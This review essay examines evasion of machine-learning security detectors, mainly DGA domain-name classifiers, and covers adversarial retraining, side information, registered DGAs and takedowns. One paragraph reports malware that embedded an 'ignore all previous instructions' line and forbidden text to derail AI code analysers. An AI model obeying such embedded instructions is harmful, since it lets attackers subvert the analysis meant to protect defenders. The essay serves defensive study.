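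Even if gradient-based attacks are rare, that may be because existing defences are weak. A phisher who can succeed by blurring a logo has no reason to do anything harder. Berlin made the same point from the defender's side, asking why Sophos should prioritise adversarial examples when so many other attacks already got through. If detectors caught the simple tricks, attackers would have more reason to try harder ones. Raff and colleagues write that if companies improve only their ordinary security and models, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option, so companies should include robustness in their long-term plans. Their formula doesn't capture this, because it treats the share of attacks as fixed, when attackers would respond to the defence.

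Apruzzese and colleagues end their paper by saying that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients", but that nobody can prove it yet, and they call for forensic methods that could. The evidence supports their claim that simple tactics are common and often sufficient, but it does not show how often sophisticated ones succeed.

### Attacks on deployed detectors since 2025

Later papers have mostly accepted their position. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals did harm with gradient-based examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that such attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases and adds no new search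 for such cases.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to this view. It examines how an attack on one learned component of Gmail's malware detection, the model that identifies file types, could weaken or bypass the whole system. The study shows that having many components doesn't always protect a system, since attacking one of them can compromise the whole. It was a test by researchers, so it doesn't show that criminals do the same. Nasr and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could manage without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best.

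Field evidence from phishing still resembles the 2022 case study. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 386 verified phishing emails for ten ways of obscuring the text. Putting text inside an image or encoding it in Base64, a standard format, was associated with lower spam scores, while malformed web code was associated with higher ones. These are correlations for one filter, but none of the techniques requires a model of the filter.

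Some phishers avoid having to fool a classifier by keeping their pages away from it, which works however robust the classifier is. *PhishLumos* (2025) analyses phishing links that Japan's national computer emergency team had verified but whose content automated tools could not read properly. In 38.8% of these cases, the site showed the tools different content or redirected them deceptively. Another 37.6% were inaccessible or blocked scanners, though some of those pages may simply have gone offline.

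Malware authors have also begun to include text aimed at AI systems that analyse code. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample containing a plain-English instruction to ignore all previous instructions. The instruction failed against the language models the researchers tried, and the sample looked like an experiment or an isolated component. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) discusses spyware that used forbidden text to discourage analysis by AI tools. In both cases the malware authors clearly had AI models in mind, but they attacked them with ordinary sentences.

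## The view that the contest was decided outside the domain name

Both sides of the DGA contest may have gained most from methods that did not depend on the domain name itself, much like phishers who hide their pages from scanners. On this view, attackers gained more from changing how they register domains and reach their controllers than from disguising names, and defenders gained more from examining what surrounds a name than from studying its spelling.

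No author argues for all of this view. Researchers at the DNS security company Infoblox describe the change on the attackers' side. On the defenders' side, Peck and colleagues called additional information "perhaps the most realistic defense" against attacks like CharBot, and Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez conclude that detectors that use it consistently outperform those that use only the name. None of them measures whether these changes mattered more than the contest over spelling.

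### Registering every name

An ordinary DGA has two weaknesses for its operator. Analysts can extract the algorithm from the malware, and the search for a registered name produces many NXDomain responses. A registered DGA removes both weaknesses because the operator runs the algorithm privately and registers every name it produces. When the names are for malware, the operator puts a few of them into each copy, so an infected computer looks up a name that exists and gets an address at once. In the fictional botnet of 2,000 computers, the morning's 822,000 failed lookups would fall to almost none.

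Malware authors invented DGAs because fixed names were too easy to block, but Infoblox's *Registered DGAs*, a research paper from July 2024, gives several reasons for going back to fixed names. The malware can store its names in encoded form, so a simple search of the file doesn't reveal them. An analyst who extracts them learns only those names, not the ones the operator will use next week. Criminals who spread malware by email can also send a new version with new names every day, or even every hour. This malware is often a loader, a program that installs other malware, and it has probably done so by the time defenders block its names.

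This secrecy has drawbacks for the operator, who has to buy every name in a registered DGA rather than one or two from a long list. Names can be cheap, however. Infoblox put the cost of one owner's 500,000 names at over $1 million, or about $2 each. The malware also loses its means of recovery, because a computer that carries only a few fixed names can't compute another when defenders block them all. The method therefore suits a loader better than a botnet that has to survive for years.

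Attackers who own the names early can also wait before using them. New domains attract suspicion, and waiting can make them look more credible. Wise, writing for Infoblox, describes an attacker who left domains unused for about three months before a campaign in June 2023.

Infoblox did learn to predict the names of one registered DGA, used by Hancitor, a loader that criminals spread through malicious email attachments for most of a decade. According to Barnett, also of Infoblox, the three controller names in a single sample showed no obvious pattern. But a larger collection included "dintretonid", "dintretrewor" and "dintrolletone", and the same letter sequences kept recurring. Infoblox recognised the pattern in 2018 and built a statistical model of it. The company combined the model with what it knew about how the operators registered and configured their domains, and could then block Hancitor's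 names before a campaign used them. Barnett doesn't say how many names the system caught or missed.

Hancitor fits the view only partly, because some of the evidence came from spelling. It helped to compare many names from the same owner, which a classifier that judges one name at a time can't do.

### How common registered DGAs are

Infoblox's detectors found over 2 million names from registered DGAs between 17 October 2023 and 17 April 2024, or about 11,000 a day. The company sorted them into roughly 52,000 groups, averaging about 40 names each, and believes each group had a single owner.

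Most of these names were probably not malware controllers. Infoblox found registered DGAs behind phishing, spam, scams, gambling sites and VPN services, and acknowledged that legitimate businesses use them too. The registrar Namecheap offers its customers a tool for generating variations on a name. Infoblox did not know the purpose of thousands of the algorithms it detected. It wrote that ordinary DGAs were still the most popular choice among malware authors. This is consistent with Wise's earlier report that they were less common than they had been five to seven years before.

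The company also has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, because it sells automated detection of registered DGAs, which Barnett calls "the only viable defense" against them. It gives no error rate for the detectors that produced the count.

The most striking example for this view turned out to be a mistake. Infoblox's *Revolver Rabbit’s Million-Dollar Masquerade* (2024), a press release, described a criminal who had registered over 500,000 domains. Infoblox had tracked the domains for nearly a year without working out what they were for, then found some of them in samples of XLoader, malware that steals information. It concluded that the owner, whom it named Revolver Rabbit, used the domains as controllers and decoys, and that the malware must be very profitable to justify the cost.

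After publication, Infoblox established that Revolver Rabbit was an advertising network. Barnett's post includes the correction, but the press release does not. The network told Infoblox that it drops domains when a campaign no longer needs them. In several malware samples, the supposed controller was a domain that the network had stopped using. Criminals may have acquired the dropped domains, but neither Infoblox nor the network could confirm this.

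Revolver Rabbit's 500,000 domains equal a quarter of the six-month count, but Infoblox doesn't say how many of them the count includes. The mistake is a reason to be careful with the rest of the count, because an advertiser who buys domains in bulk can look much like a criminal who does.

Independent research confirms that criminals register many names at once, but the measured share depends on how bulk registration is defined. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) examined 1.36 million domains that at least five security scanners had flagged and that attackers had apparently registered themselves. All first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal between January and May 2026. They found that 77.9% belonged to a batch, defined as five or more of these domains with the same registrar and registration date. This definition is loose,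 since five unrelated criminals could easily have bought domains on the same day from the registrar that sold 147,425 of them. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) also requires the names to resemble each other, and by that definition only 7.9% of the domains in a phishing dataset were registered in bulk.

It is also doubtful that neural networks drove criminals to registered DGAs. Researchers published the first neural detector only in 2016. Infoblox found a registered DGA in 2017 in the Magnitude exploit kit, a toolkit for infecting people's computers through their web browsers, and another in Hancitor in 2018. Infoblox attributes the method's appeal to the problems of reverse engineering and NXDomain responses, and doesn't mention string-only classifiers as a cause.

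Names that criminals register for immediate use can be hard for classifiers to detect. A link in a phishing text message has to work when the victim taps it, so the sender must already have registered the domain. In *Gravity Falls*, Wong (2026) tested four detectors on domains from phishing texts sent between 2022 and 2025. Two used simpler analysis of the characters and two used machine learning. Wong concluded that the traditional methods and some common learned detectors were poorly suited to these changing names, and recommended using more context.

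### Other routes to a controller

Some malware can operate without a domain of its own. A peer-to-peer botnet, for example, has no central server to seize. GameOver Zeus, a banking botnet that the FBI and its partners disrupted in June 2014, worked this way and kept a DGA as a backup. Other malware gets its commands from popular websites. Hammertoss, which the security company FireEye described in 2015 and attributed to a Russian espionage group, used Twitter and GitHub. A string-only classifier finds nothing suspicious in the names of such sites, and many companies can't block them without disrupting their own work.

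Legitimate software uses the same idea. Infoblox describes a VPN application, SetupVPN, that comes with a list of servers. If none of them responds, the application can apparently fetch an updated list from public code repositories.

Attackers can also send commands through the domain name system (DNS). Infoblox (2025) reported that an attacker it calls Detour Dog had compromised thousands of websites and was controlling them through DNS text records, which normally hold notes about a domain. In April 2023, unusual DNS traffic led Infoblox to find the remote-control program Pupy communicating through DNS in several company networks, where it had gone unnoticed for a year.

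These cases show that the alternatives work, but not how many criminals use them. DGAs also remain in use. According to EfficientIP's *2026 DNS Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), they appeared throughout 2025 and accounted for 1.3% of the DNS traffic that matched a threat category, compared with 30.4% for phishing. The DGA figure excludes any that the company's systems failed to recognise.

### Evidence beyond the spelling

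Side information helps because an attacker who disguises a name may still leave traces elsewhere, such as in the domain's age or its server's location. The detection rate can still exceed the false positive rate by at most *d*, but *d* is now the distance between generated and legitimate domains based on both their names and their side information. Adding information can't make this distance smaller. If the domains behave differently, a detector can use that difference even when the generated names perfectly imitate legitimate spelling.

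Sivaguru, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Inline Detection of DGA Domains Using Side Information*, tested how much information outside the domain name helps a detector that has to decide immediately. Their detector lets a DNS lookup go ahead and examines the reply before the computer receives it. It uses nine properties, including the number of addresses, the countries they are in, and how long other machines may store the reply. The median time allowed for storage was 900 seconds for generated domains and 3,600 for legitimate ones. The researchers left out anything that required a history of earlier traffic, as well as registration records, which take too long to fetch.

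Sivaguru and colleagues trained several detectors on 600,000 generated and 600,000 legitimate domains from real traffic, excluding malware that builds names from words. The table gives the detection rates on ordinary generated domains and on CharBot's names. They report all measures at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Information used | Detector | Ordinary malware | CharBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS reply | Random forest | 16.2% | 1.7% |
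| Name | Random forest | 97.4% | 3.8% |
| Name | Neural network | 98.8% | 8.0% |
| Name and DNS reply | Random forest | 99.4% | 20.1% |
| Name and DNS reply | Network and forest combined | 99.9% | 15.8% |

Adding the DNS reply to the name raised the forest's detection of CharBot from 3.8% to 20.1%, even though the reply was a poor guide by itself. At such a strict threshold, a slightly odd name or reply is presumably not enough to raise an alarm alone, but the two together sometimes are.

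Suppose that an operator registers one CharBot name a day and an infected computer looks it up. The neural network has an 8% chance of flagging that day's name, and the better forest has a 20% chance. Over ten days, the chance of at least one alarm is 57% with the network and 89% with the forest, if the days are independent. The forest would be more useful to a defender trying to find the infected computer, but the malware would still reach its controller on most days.

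In an experiment by Sivaguru and colleagues, 79.94% of CharBot's names passed a detector with side information, although CharBot disguised only their spelling. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had used CharBot in real malware, so its names had no DNS replies to examine. The researchers instead gave each name the DNS data of a randomly chosen domain from real malware. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez report the figure correctly, but the experiment didn't test their conclusion that a sophisticated imitator can evade such a detector by understanding how its features depend on each other.

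The result is better evidence that these nine properties are weak than that side information is weak in general. A defender with registration records and past traffic might do better than this detector, though an attacker who also imitated legitimate DNS replies might do better than CharBot.

Sivaguru and colleagues also ran their detectors on one day of real traffic, about 66 million resolved names, including repeats. The neural network flagged 3.4 million and the forest with side information flagged 1.9 million, but about 1.15 million of the names flagged by each were in Plohmann's archive of generated domains. This suggests side information greatly reduces false alarms. However, about 97% of the traffic that matched the archive also matched Alexa's ranking of popular websites, so it is unclear how much of it was malicious.

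Detectors that can wait have more evidence to use. *DomainDynamics* (2024) describes a system that judges domains by changes over their life cycle. Over 28 days in late 2022, the system assessed 55.6 million newly resolved names and 3.9 million newly registered ones. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100,000 flagged names daily for a month. A commercial service identified 16,674 of them as DGA-generated controller names that were used after the system had flagged them. However, the service recognised only known DGAs, whose names a defender could have computed in advance. The check can't show how well the system would find an unknown generator, or how many of the other 83,326 names were harmless.

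### Graph-based detectors

A domain may look harmless until a defender sees what it is connected to. In *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection*, Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues (2023) explain how some detectors use these connections. The defender uses DNS logs to build a graph whose points are domains, IP addresses and computers. Lines join each computer to the domains it looked up, and each domain to the addresses it uses. Lines can also join domains with similar names. The defender labels the domains already known to be good or bad, and a graph neural network learns how much each kind of connection reveals about the remaining domains.

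Suppose a computer in the example office looks up one of CharBot's names. The spelling doesn't look suspicious, but the name leads to a server that also hosts three known phishing domains. A graph-based detector can use that connection, which isn't available to a classifier that only examines the string. Such connections should also help against registered DGAs, because an attacker who owns hundreds of domains will find it costly to keep them all separate.

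But researchers have also evaded these detectors. Nazzal and colleagues report a success rate of over 80% against a leading graph-based detector, using real-world data. The attack is possible because a domain's owner can choose its name and the address it points to, and so can change part of the defender's graph. Disguising domains one at a time can make innocent neighbours look malicious, which may draw attention to the attack, so the method coordinates changes across many of the attacker's domains.

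The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works internally, but does need to see how it classifies a number of domains to train a substitute. This may be difficult if the detector runs inside another company. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez argue that context makes attacks harder because the attacker has to imitate behaviour as well as spelling. Nazzal and colleagues' attack is consistent with this, since it takes much more work than CharBot's, which changes two letters.

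Criminals can blur the connections more easily by putting their domains behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors. Mashood and Nabeel found that eight of the ten addresses serving the most malicious domains belonged to Cloudflare. Two of the addresses each served over 230,000 malicious domains. Many legitimate sites also use Cloudflare, so a shared address there is weak evidence against a domain. The relay also hides the server that holds the content.

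### Takedowns and action by registries

However well an attacker disguises a domain, somebody has to sell it and keep it working. Registrars, which sell domains, and registries, which run the top-level domains, can therefore intervene without a classifier. In the Avalanche case, registries could block names a year ahead because investigators had the algorithms. With a registered DGA, they have no list of future names, so they have to act when the attacker buys the domain or after somebody reports it.

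At the point of sale, registrars can check customers more strictly or limit bulk purchases. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* reports that these measures significantly reduce malicious use of bulk registration. Price seems to matter too. *INFERMAL* (2025) cites earlier research that found 331 times as many phishing domains in top-level domains that gave names away as in those that charged. Mashood and Nabeel recommend limits on same-day purchases. By their figures, four registrars sold over 36% of the domains that attackers had created, which suggests that a few companies could make a difference. But an attacker can spread purchases over several days, which *INFERMAL* notes could also defeat models that look for bulk registration.

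Once a domain has been sold, the usual remedies are to suspend or sinkhole it. Since April 2024, contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, have required registrars and registries to act when they have good evidence that a domain serves malware, botnets or phishing. The number of suspect domains makes this difficult. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* counts nearly 85 million new names in generic top-level domains, such as .com, in 2025. By mid-May 2026, 8.5 million of them were on blocklists, or about 23,000 for each day of 2025.

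Defenders can reduce the work by starting with the busiest domains. In Mashood and Nabeel's data, the median malicious domain had 493 recorded DNS queries, while the top 1% each had more than about 91,600. Sinkholing those first would protect far more people than treating all domains alike. Finding malicious domains quickly is harder. About 30% of the domains appeared in VirusTotal within a week of registration, but half took 60 days or longer. Some of those may have been sitting unused, as in the campaign that Wise describes, while others may have been doing harm before anyone noticed.

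Pressure on one group of companies may also send criminals to another. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* for July to December 2025 reports that the number of botnet controllers fell at almost all of the large cloud companies that often appear in its rankings, apparently because the companies had finally acted. In the same six months, the number of .ru domains hosting controllers rose by 3,741%, and new controller domains at one Russian registrar rose by 9,608%. Operators may have moved to places where they expected less interference, but the percentages alone can't show that the same operators were involved.

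## Whether retraining can keep pace with evasion

The simplest response to an evasive generator is to add its names to the detector's training data and retrain. Researchers disagree about how well this adversarial retraining works. Peck and colleagues concluded that it was not a viable defence against CharBot, and Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez describe a "retraining bottleneck" that keeps defenders behind. But in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) call a more thorough version necessary for practical use. Much of the disagreement arises because they tested different things.

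### Retraining on CharBot's names

Peck and colleagues took the neural network that had caught only 5.58% of CharBot's names and retrained it three times, each time adding 100,000 names from a different generator. They tested it on 10,000 further names from each generator. The table gives the detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Names added to the training data | Ordinary malware | CharBot | DeepDGA | DeceptionDGA |
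|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.79% | 5.58% | 33.98% | 4.02% |
| CharBot | 95.50% | 55.19% | 92.54% | 19.69% |
| DeepDGA | 96.65% | 12.39% | 98.35% | 7.34% |
| DeceptionDGA | 95.17% | 23.59% | 88.71% | 40.29% |

Retraining on CharBot made the network ten times as likely to catch its names, but lowered detection of ordinary malware by about one percentage point. Peck and colleagues still considered this inadequate, since nearly half of the CharBot names got through. The random forest with 26 hand-made features did much worse, with its detection rate rising only from 1.69% to 1.84%. When they allowed 1% false positives, though, the forest's detection rate rose from 27.59% to 64.33%. Retraining had improved its ability to recognise CharBot names, but too many legitimate names received equally suspicious scores for this to help when fewer false positives were allowed.

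The DeepDGA row may contain a copying error, because the paper prints the same detection rate at both false positive rates for each of CharBot, DeepDGA and DeceptionDGA. A detector that raises more false alarms should normally catch more generated names. The paper's text says that the retrained network catches close to 99% of DeepDGA's names, so 98.35% is probably about right.

Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez's review gives a much gloomier summary, citing Peck and colleagues for the claim that evasion rates exceeding 77.74% persist even after retraining. The number matches one result in that paper, for the random forest with FANCI's features, which caught 22.26% of CharBot's names after retraining. This was the weakest of the three detectors, catching only about 74% of ordinary generated domains, and several of its features were useless because the test names had no subdomains. The result also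 comes from the looser setting of 1% false positives, at which 19% of CharBot's names evaded the retrained neural network and 36% evaded the other forest. The 77.74% figure therefore describes one poor detector and is weak evidence about retraining in general. Elsewhere, the review gives 79.80% for the same experiment, which doesn't match anything in Peck and colleagues' table.

### Whether retraining helps against other generators

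Peck and colleagues' table shows that training a detector on one evasive generator sometimes helps it detect another. Training on CharBot raised the detection of DeepDGA to 92.54%, almost as high as training on DeepDGA itself, but training on DeepDGA raised the detection of CharBot only to 12.39%. Perhaps a network trained to detect close imitations of legitimate names can also easily detect cruder ones.

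Other results are just as mixed. According to Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, Zheng and colleagues (2021) raised detection of known evasive generators from 63% to 92% by retraining, but detection of unseen ones stayed at about 56%. Zheng and colleagues also cleaned up the names before the detector classified them, which improved accuracy by 20% on average without full retraining.

The most impressive recovery is against a generator that used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies names and keeps the best. The review reports that the generator cut a detector's accuracy to 0.47% and that retraining restored it to 98.15%. The first figure presumably covers only generated names, since a detector that was wrong about nearly all names could be made accurate by reversing its answers. Retraining may not explain the whole recovery. The original paper, *Detection of algorithmically-generated domains*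 (2020), by Alaeiyan, Conti and colleagues, attributes its 98.19% accuracy to additional measurements of how random and how pronounceable a name is. The generator had used the same two properties to choose its names, so the defenders knew what to measure. They would not know this for an unfamiliar generator.

An attacker can also respond to the retrained detector. In an experiment with malware files, *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) reports that retrained detectors caught every disguised sample until the researchers retrained the generator too, after which a random forest caught 0.29%. For domain names, Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez cite a 2025 generator by Pregardier and colleagues that keeps learning from its own successful evasions. They say that even rigorous retraining fails to contain it, but give no detection rates. Such a generator also needs to know which names succeeded, which an attacker can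 learn much more easily from a copy of the detector than from one running inside somebody else's network.

Most researchers have not tested retraining in a way that could show whether it keeps pace with evasion. Drichel and colleagues examined 14 earlier papers on evasive DGAs. Five did no retraining, four tested the retrained detector only against the attack it had trained on, and the other five tested it against one or two unfamiliar attacks.

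### Training against 32 attacks

In their own, far larger experiment, Drichel and colleagues attacked the network again at every step of its training, so that it kept training on names designed to exploit its current weaknesses. Ordinary retraining uses a fixed list of evasive names. They used 32 attacks and assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its gradients. They also put no limit on how much an attack could change a name, because people don't usually read the names that malware looks up. Against an ordinary detector, 19 of the attacks succeeded almost every time.

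Gradient-based attacks don't work directly on text. The network first turns each character into 128 numbers, and an attack can adjust those numbers until the network misclassifies the name, but the adjusted numbers usually don't match any real character. Drichel and colleagues therefore wrote procedures that convert them into a valid domain name, although the network can then classify that name correctly. Their best training scheme alternated between training on the adjusted numbers and training on the converted names.

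The table shows the share of names that the detector missed before and after this training. The results for hyphens and length are averages over five training runs, and the others come from the first run. The HotFlip attack searches for the character changes most likely to mislead the network.

| Attack | Used in training | Ordinary detector missed | Robust detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Yes | over 99% | 96% |
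| MaskDGA, with full knowledge of the detector | Yes | 99% | 77% |
| Names with many hyphens | No | 99.9% | 40.0% |
| Very long names | No | 96.0% | 2.4% |
| MaskDGA, ready-made names | No | 78% | 48% |
| DeepDGA, ready-made names | No | 25% | 18% |
| DeceptionDGA, ready-made names | No | 74% | 74% |
| Khaos, ready-made names | No | 79% | 80% |

Robust training worked best against attacks that exploit accidental patterns in the data. Hyphens were common in the legitimate names and almost absent from the malicious ones, so the ordinary detector had learned to treat them as a sign that a name was legitimate. Robust training largely corrected this, even though neither of the two attacks that exploited such patterns was used in the training. It did nothing against DeceptionDGA or the GAN-based generator Khaos, which both copy the statistics of legitimate names.

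Drichel and colleagues also tested how the detector would cope with a new attack by leaving one group of attacks out of training at a time. Without MaskDGA in training, the detector missed 92% of MaskDGA's names instead of 77%. Most other omissions had less effect, perhaps because many of the 32 attacks are closely related. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, supports training on varied attacks. After a detector was trained against one attack, that attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time and an unfamiliar one 62.4%. Training on a more diverse set of evasions gave significantly better protection against both.

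Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez argue that making a detector more robust always reduces its accuracy on ordinary data or requires more computation, which they call a "robustness tax". Drichel and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they tested both versions of the detector on 373 million failed lookups from the company Siemens and on names from 46 malware generators. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, average detection rose from 69.0% to 73.3%. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) likewise reports that adversarial training made a detector of malicious software packages more robust without changing its ordinary performance.

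The robust detector raised average detection from 75.8% to 80.5% on 27 generators that had appeared after the training data. Over half of that gain came from one family, Enviserv, where detection rose from 33% to nearly 100%. The detector still caught under 12% of the names from three other families. The improvement is therefore modest on average, and a defender can't count on it for any particular new generator.

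### Training on failed lookups

Defenders can also change the legitimate half of the training data. In *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers*, Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues (2020) trained four detectors using legitimate names that had produced NXDomain responses in a university network. Without retraining on evasive names, the detectors caught 81% to 94% of CharBot's names at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector that caught 81% was essentially the network that Woodbridge and colleagues had designed. A similar network had caught 5.58% when Peck and colleagues trained it using the names of popular websites.

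This is the closest thing to a replication of the CharBot experiment, and it shows how much the original result depended on the choice of legitimate names. At a false positive rate of 1%, the four detectors caught between 98.1% and 99.0% of CharBot's names. Drichel and colleagues later described the detection rate as over 99%, which is roughly true only at that false positive rate.

There is reason to doubt that the detectors had learned to see through the disguise, because in 2020 they received complete names, including endings and subdomains. Names from real failed lookups come in many shapes, while CharBot's consist of one label and an ending, which may have made them easy to pick out. Drichel and Meyer later found that such detectors relied on parts of the name that an attacker can easily change. When Drichel and colleagues trained the 2024 detector only on the part that someone has to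 register, it missed 74% of DeceptionDGA's names, although the data came from the same university. The 2020 detectors had caught between 81% and 99% of them. The two tests differ in other ways, but I doubt the earlier result would hold against an attacker who studied the detector.

A detector of failed lookups can reveal an infected computer searching for its controller, but it never examines the one domain name that works, because that lookup succeeds.

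### Which costs hold defenders back

Retraining string-only classifiers takes little computation, although Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez describe continuous retraining as computationally demanding. In 2020, Drichel and colleagues trained three neural detectors on sets of about 92,000 names, and each detector took between 33 and 104 seconds on one graphics processor. If training time grows in proportion to the data, the slowest would need about 40 minutes for the two million names that Peck and colleagues used. Robust training takes longer because of the repeated attacks. But even with 1,000 times the ordinary computation, the top of the range that Raff and colleagues give for robust models, Drichel and colleagues' own network would train on the original 92,000 names in about ten hours.

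Cheap computing also lets a defender who has kept the old names prevent most forgetting by retraining on old and new names together. A network trained further on new names alone tends to stop recognising older malware families. The review cites a system by Ren and colleagues (2023) that was designed to prevent this, but its F1 score still fell from 0.93 to 0.75, while an ordinary network's fell to 0.67. Peck and colleagues kept the original data when they added CharBot's names, and the network still caught 95.50% of ordinary generated domains.

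Samples are harder to get. Peck and colleagues had written CharBot, so they could produce as many names as they wanted. A defender who faces a new generator first has to find an infected computer, and a detector that misses 94% of the names is little help in finding one. Once an analyst has extracted the algorithm, it can generate as many samples as the defender needs. Retraining is then most useful when the seed is unknown, because otherwise a blocklist is enough. The number of new seeds that Sidi and colleagues counted suggests that unknown seeds are common. A new seed usually changes the names without changing their style, and the 2020 detector recognised names from an unknown seed of the Bamital malware.

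How often a defender needs new samples depends mainly on how often new families appear. When Drichel and colleagues tested a detector on names from 17 months after its training data, the share it missed rose from about 0.02% to 0.23%. Nearly all of the increase came from four new families. Lee and colleagues found a much more severe decline, but they followed their detectors for longer, which gave new families more time to appear.

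Retraining also requires someone to label new samples. Drichel and colleagues ran their 2020 detector on a month of failed lookups at Siemens, containing 27 million different names. It flagged 69,138. Plohmann's archive already contained 13,870 of these, so a blocklist would have caught them. The researchers grouped the remaining 55,268, examined them partly by hand, and found 5,833 more generated names, including those of six apparently unknown DGAs. The other 49,435 were false alarms, about 69 an hour. A defender would therefore have to pick new training examples from the 55,268 names outside the archive, roughly nine in ten of which were false alarms.

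Each new version of the detector also needs testing for false alarms, preferably on the network where it will run. When the researchers trained their detector at the university and tested it at the company, its false positive rate was 0.47%, about three times as high as in the original test. In the 2024 experiment, some runs of robust training produced detectors much more vulnerable to certain attacks than other runs did, so Drichel and colleagues advise defenders to repeat the attacks on every finished model.

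Neither team measured how long it takes to install a new model on customers' machines. The 2020 detector was fast enough for use, since it could judge over 30,000 names a second and the company's busiest second had 2,471 failed lookups. The main work of retraining is therefore finding the first samples and checking alarms, which both take more of analysts' time than computers'.

### A hundred names in a million

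Retraining can't reduce the number of false alarms much. Suppose a network's computers look up 1,000,000 legitimate names and 100 generated ones, and the detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will raise 1,000 false alarms whatever the malware does. The table uses Peck and colleagues' detection rates for the neural network.

| Names to detect | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
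|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated domains | 97 | 1,000 | 8.8% |
| CharBot, before retraining | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| CharBot, after retraining | 55 | 1,000 | 5.2% |
| Any generator, with perfect detection | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |

Even if a detector caught every generated name, ten out of eleven of its alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be correct after retraining on CharBot, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0055%, or about one legitimate name in 18,000, without any loss of detection.

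Drichel and colleagues recommend raising an alert only when one computer has produced several alarms. Suppose the million legitimate names come from 10,000 healthy computers, 100 from each, and the 100 CharBot names come from one infected computer. The defender investigates every computer with at least three alarms. If the alarms are independent, one or two healthy computers will reach three by chance. The infected computer has a 92% chance of reaching three before retraining and is almost certain to reach three afterwards.

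Retraining makes a much bigger difference when the malware finds its server quickly. With only five lookups, the chance of three alarms is about 0.2% before retraining and 60% after. In practice, false alarms are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. Some antivirus programs look up machine-generated names, so an uninfected computer can produce many alarms.

### When overlap with legitimate names sets the limit

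A retrained detector's detection rate can't exceed its false positive rate plus *d*, the distance between generated and legitimate names, no matter how many samples it has. Measured detection rates therefore give a minimum for *d*. After retraining, the neural network caught 81.08% of CharBot's names at a false positive rate of 1%, so *d* must have been at least about 0.80. The minimum is about 0.70 for DeceptionDGA and over 0.97 for DeepDGA, which means that none of these generators came close to imitating legitimate names perfectly. The original network missed most of CharBot's names because it had not learned the difference, so Peck and colleagues' results don't establish that the weakness is inherent in string-only classifiers. But a large *d* doesn't guarantee good detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%, because a detector may be able to use some of the difference only by raising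 more false alarms.

A cleverer generator could make *d* smaller, but the operator also needs names that nobody has registered. Peck and colleagues found that a version of CharBot that stayed closer to the original names was harder to detect, but more of its names were already registered. This limits how closely a method as simple as CharBot can imitate real names, though it is less of a limit for a generator that invents plausible new ones.

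Drichel and colleagues defend their robust detector by arguing that an attacker with full knowledge and no restrictions will eventually produce names that follow the same distribution as legitimate ones, and that a detector should accept such names. As evidence, they report that the names that fooled the robust detector had become similar to legitimate ones in length and characters. This is weak evidence that the distributions really overlap, because the third version of DeceptionDGA also matched length and character frequencies, yet the neural network that Spooren and colleagues trained on its names was still 92.9% accurate. HotFlip's 96% success may therefore reflect weaknesses that further training could remove.

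A retrained detector that is good enough to find infected computers may still be too weak to block the malware. Suppose an operator registers one name a day for ten days. A detector that catches 98.35% of DeepDGA's names has about an 85% chance of blocking all ten. One that catches 55.19% of CharBot's names has about a 0.3% chance, so the malware would almost certainly reach its controller. To block CharBot reliably, the detector would need to be much better at telling malicious names from legitimate ones by their spelling, or use side information of the kind that Sivaguru and colleagues tested.

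## Why malware authors mostly kept simple generators

Nobody has reported finding CharBot in real malware, so defenders have only had to retrain against it in laboratories. Plohmann's archive is the best record of what malware authors use instead. Wordlist generators have stayed a small minority there, making up three of 40 families in 2015 and 15 of 148 (about 10%) in the data up to 2025 that Lee and colleagues used.

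The archive grew a lot between those dates. Plohmann and colleagues had 43 families and variants in 2016. *First Step Towards EXPLAINable DGA Multiclass Classification* (2021) gives 92, and *Detecting Unknown DGAs without Context Information* (2022) gives 94. In the data that Lee and colleagues used, the running total rises slowly from 58 families in 2017 to 81 in 2023, then reaches 148 in 2024. Only one new family is dated to 2023, so the 67 dated to 2024 probably didn't all appear that year. More likely, the archive's maintainers added or re-dated many at once. The 10% therefore describes the archive as it stood in 2025 and doesn't show whether words were becoming more popular with malware authors.

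Wordlist generators predate the neural detectors. Plohmann's source for Suppobox is a paper from the 2013 Black Hat security conference, three years before Woodbridge and colleagues published their network. *Popularity-Based Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms* called dictionary words the "next obvious evolutionary step" for botnets, but a few malware authors had already started using them, and most never adopted them.

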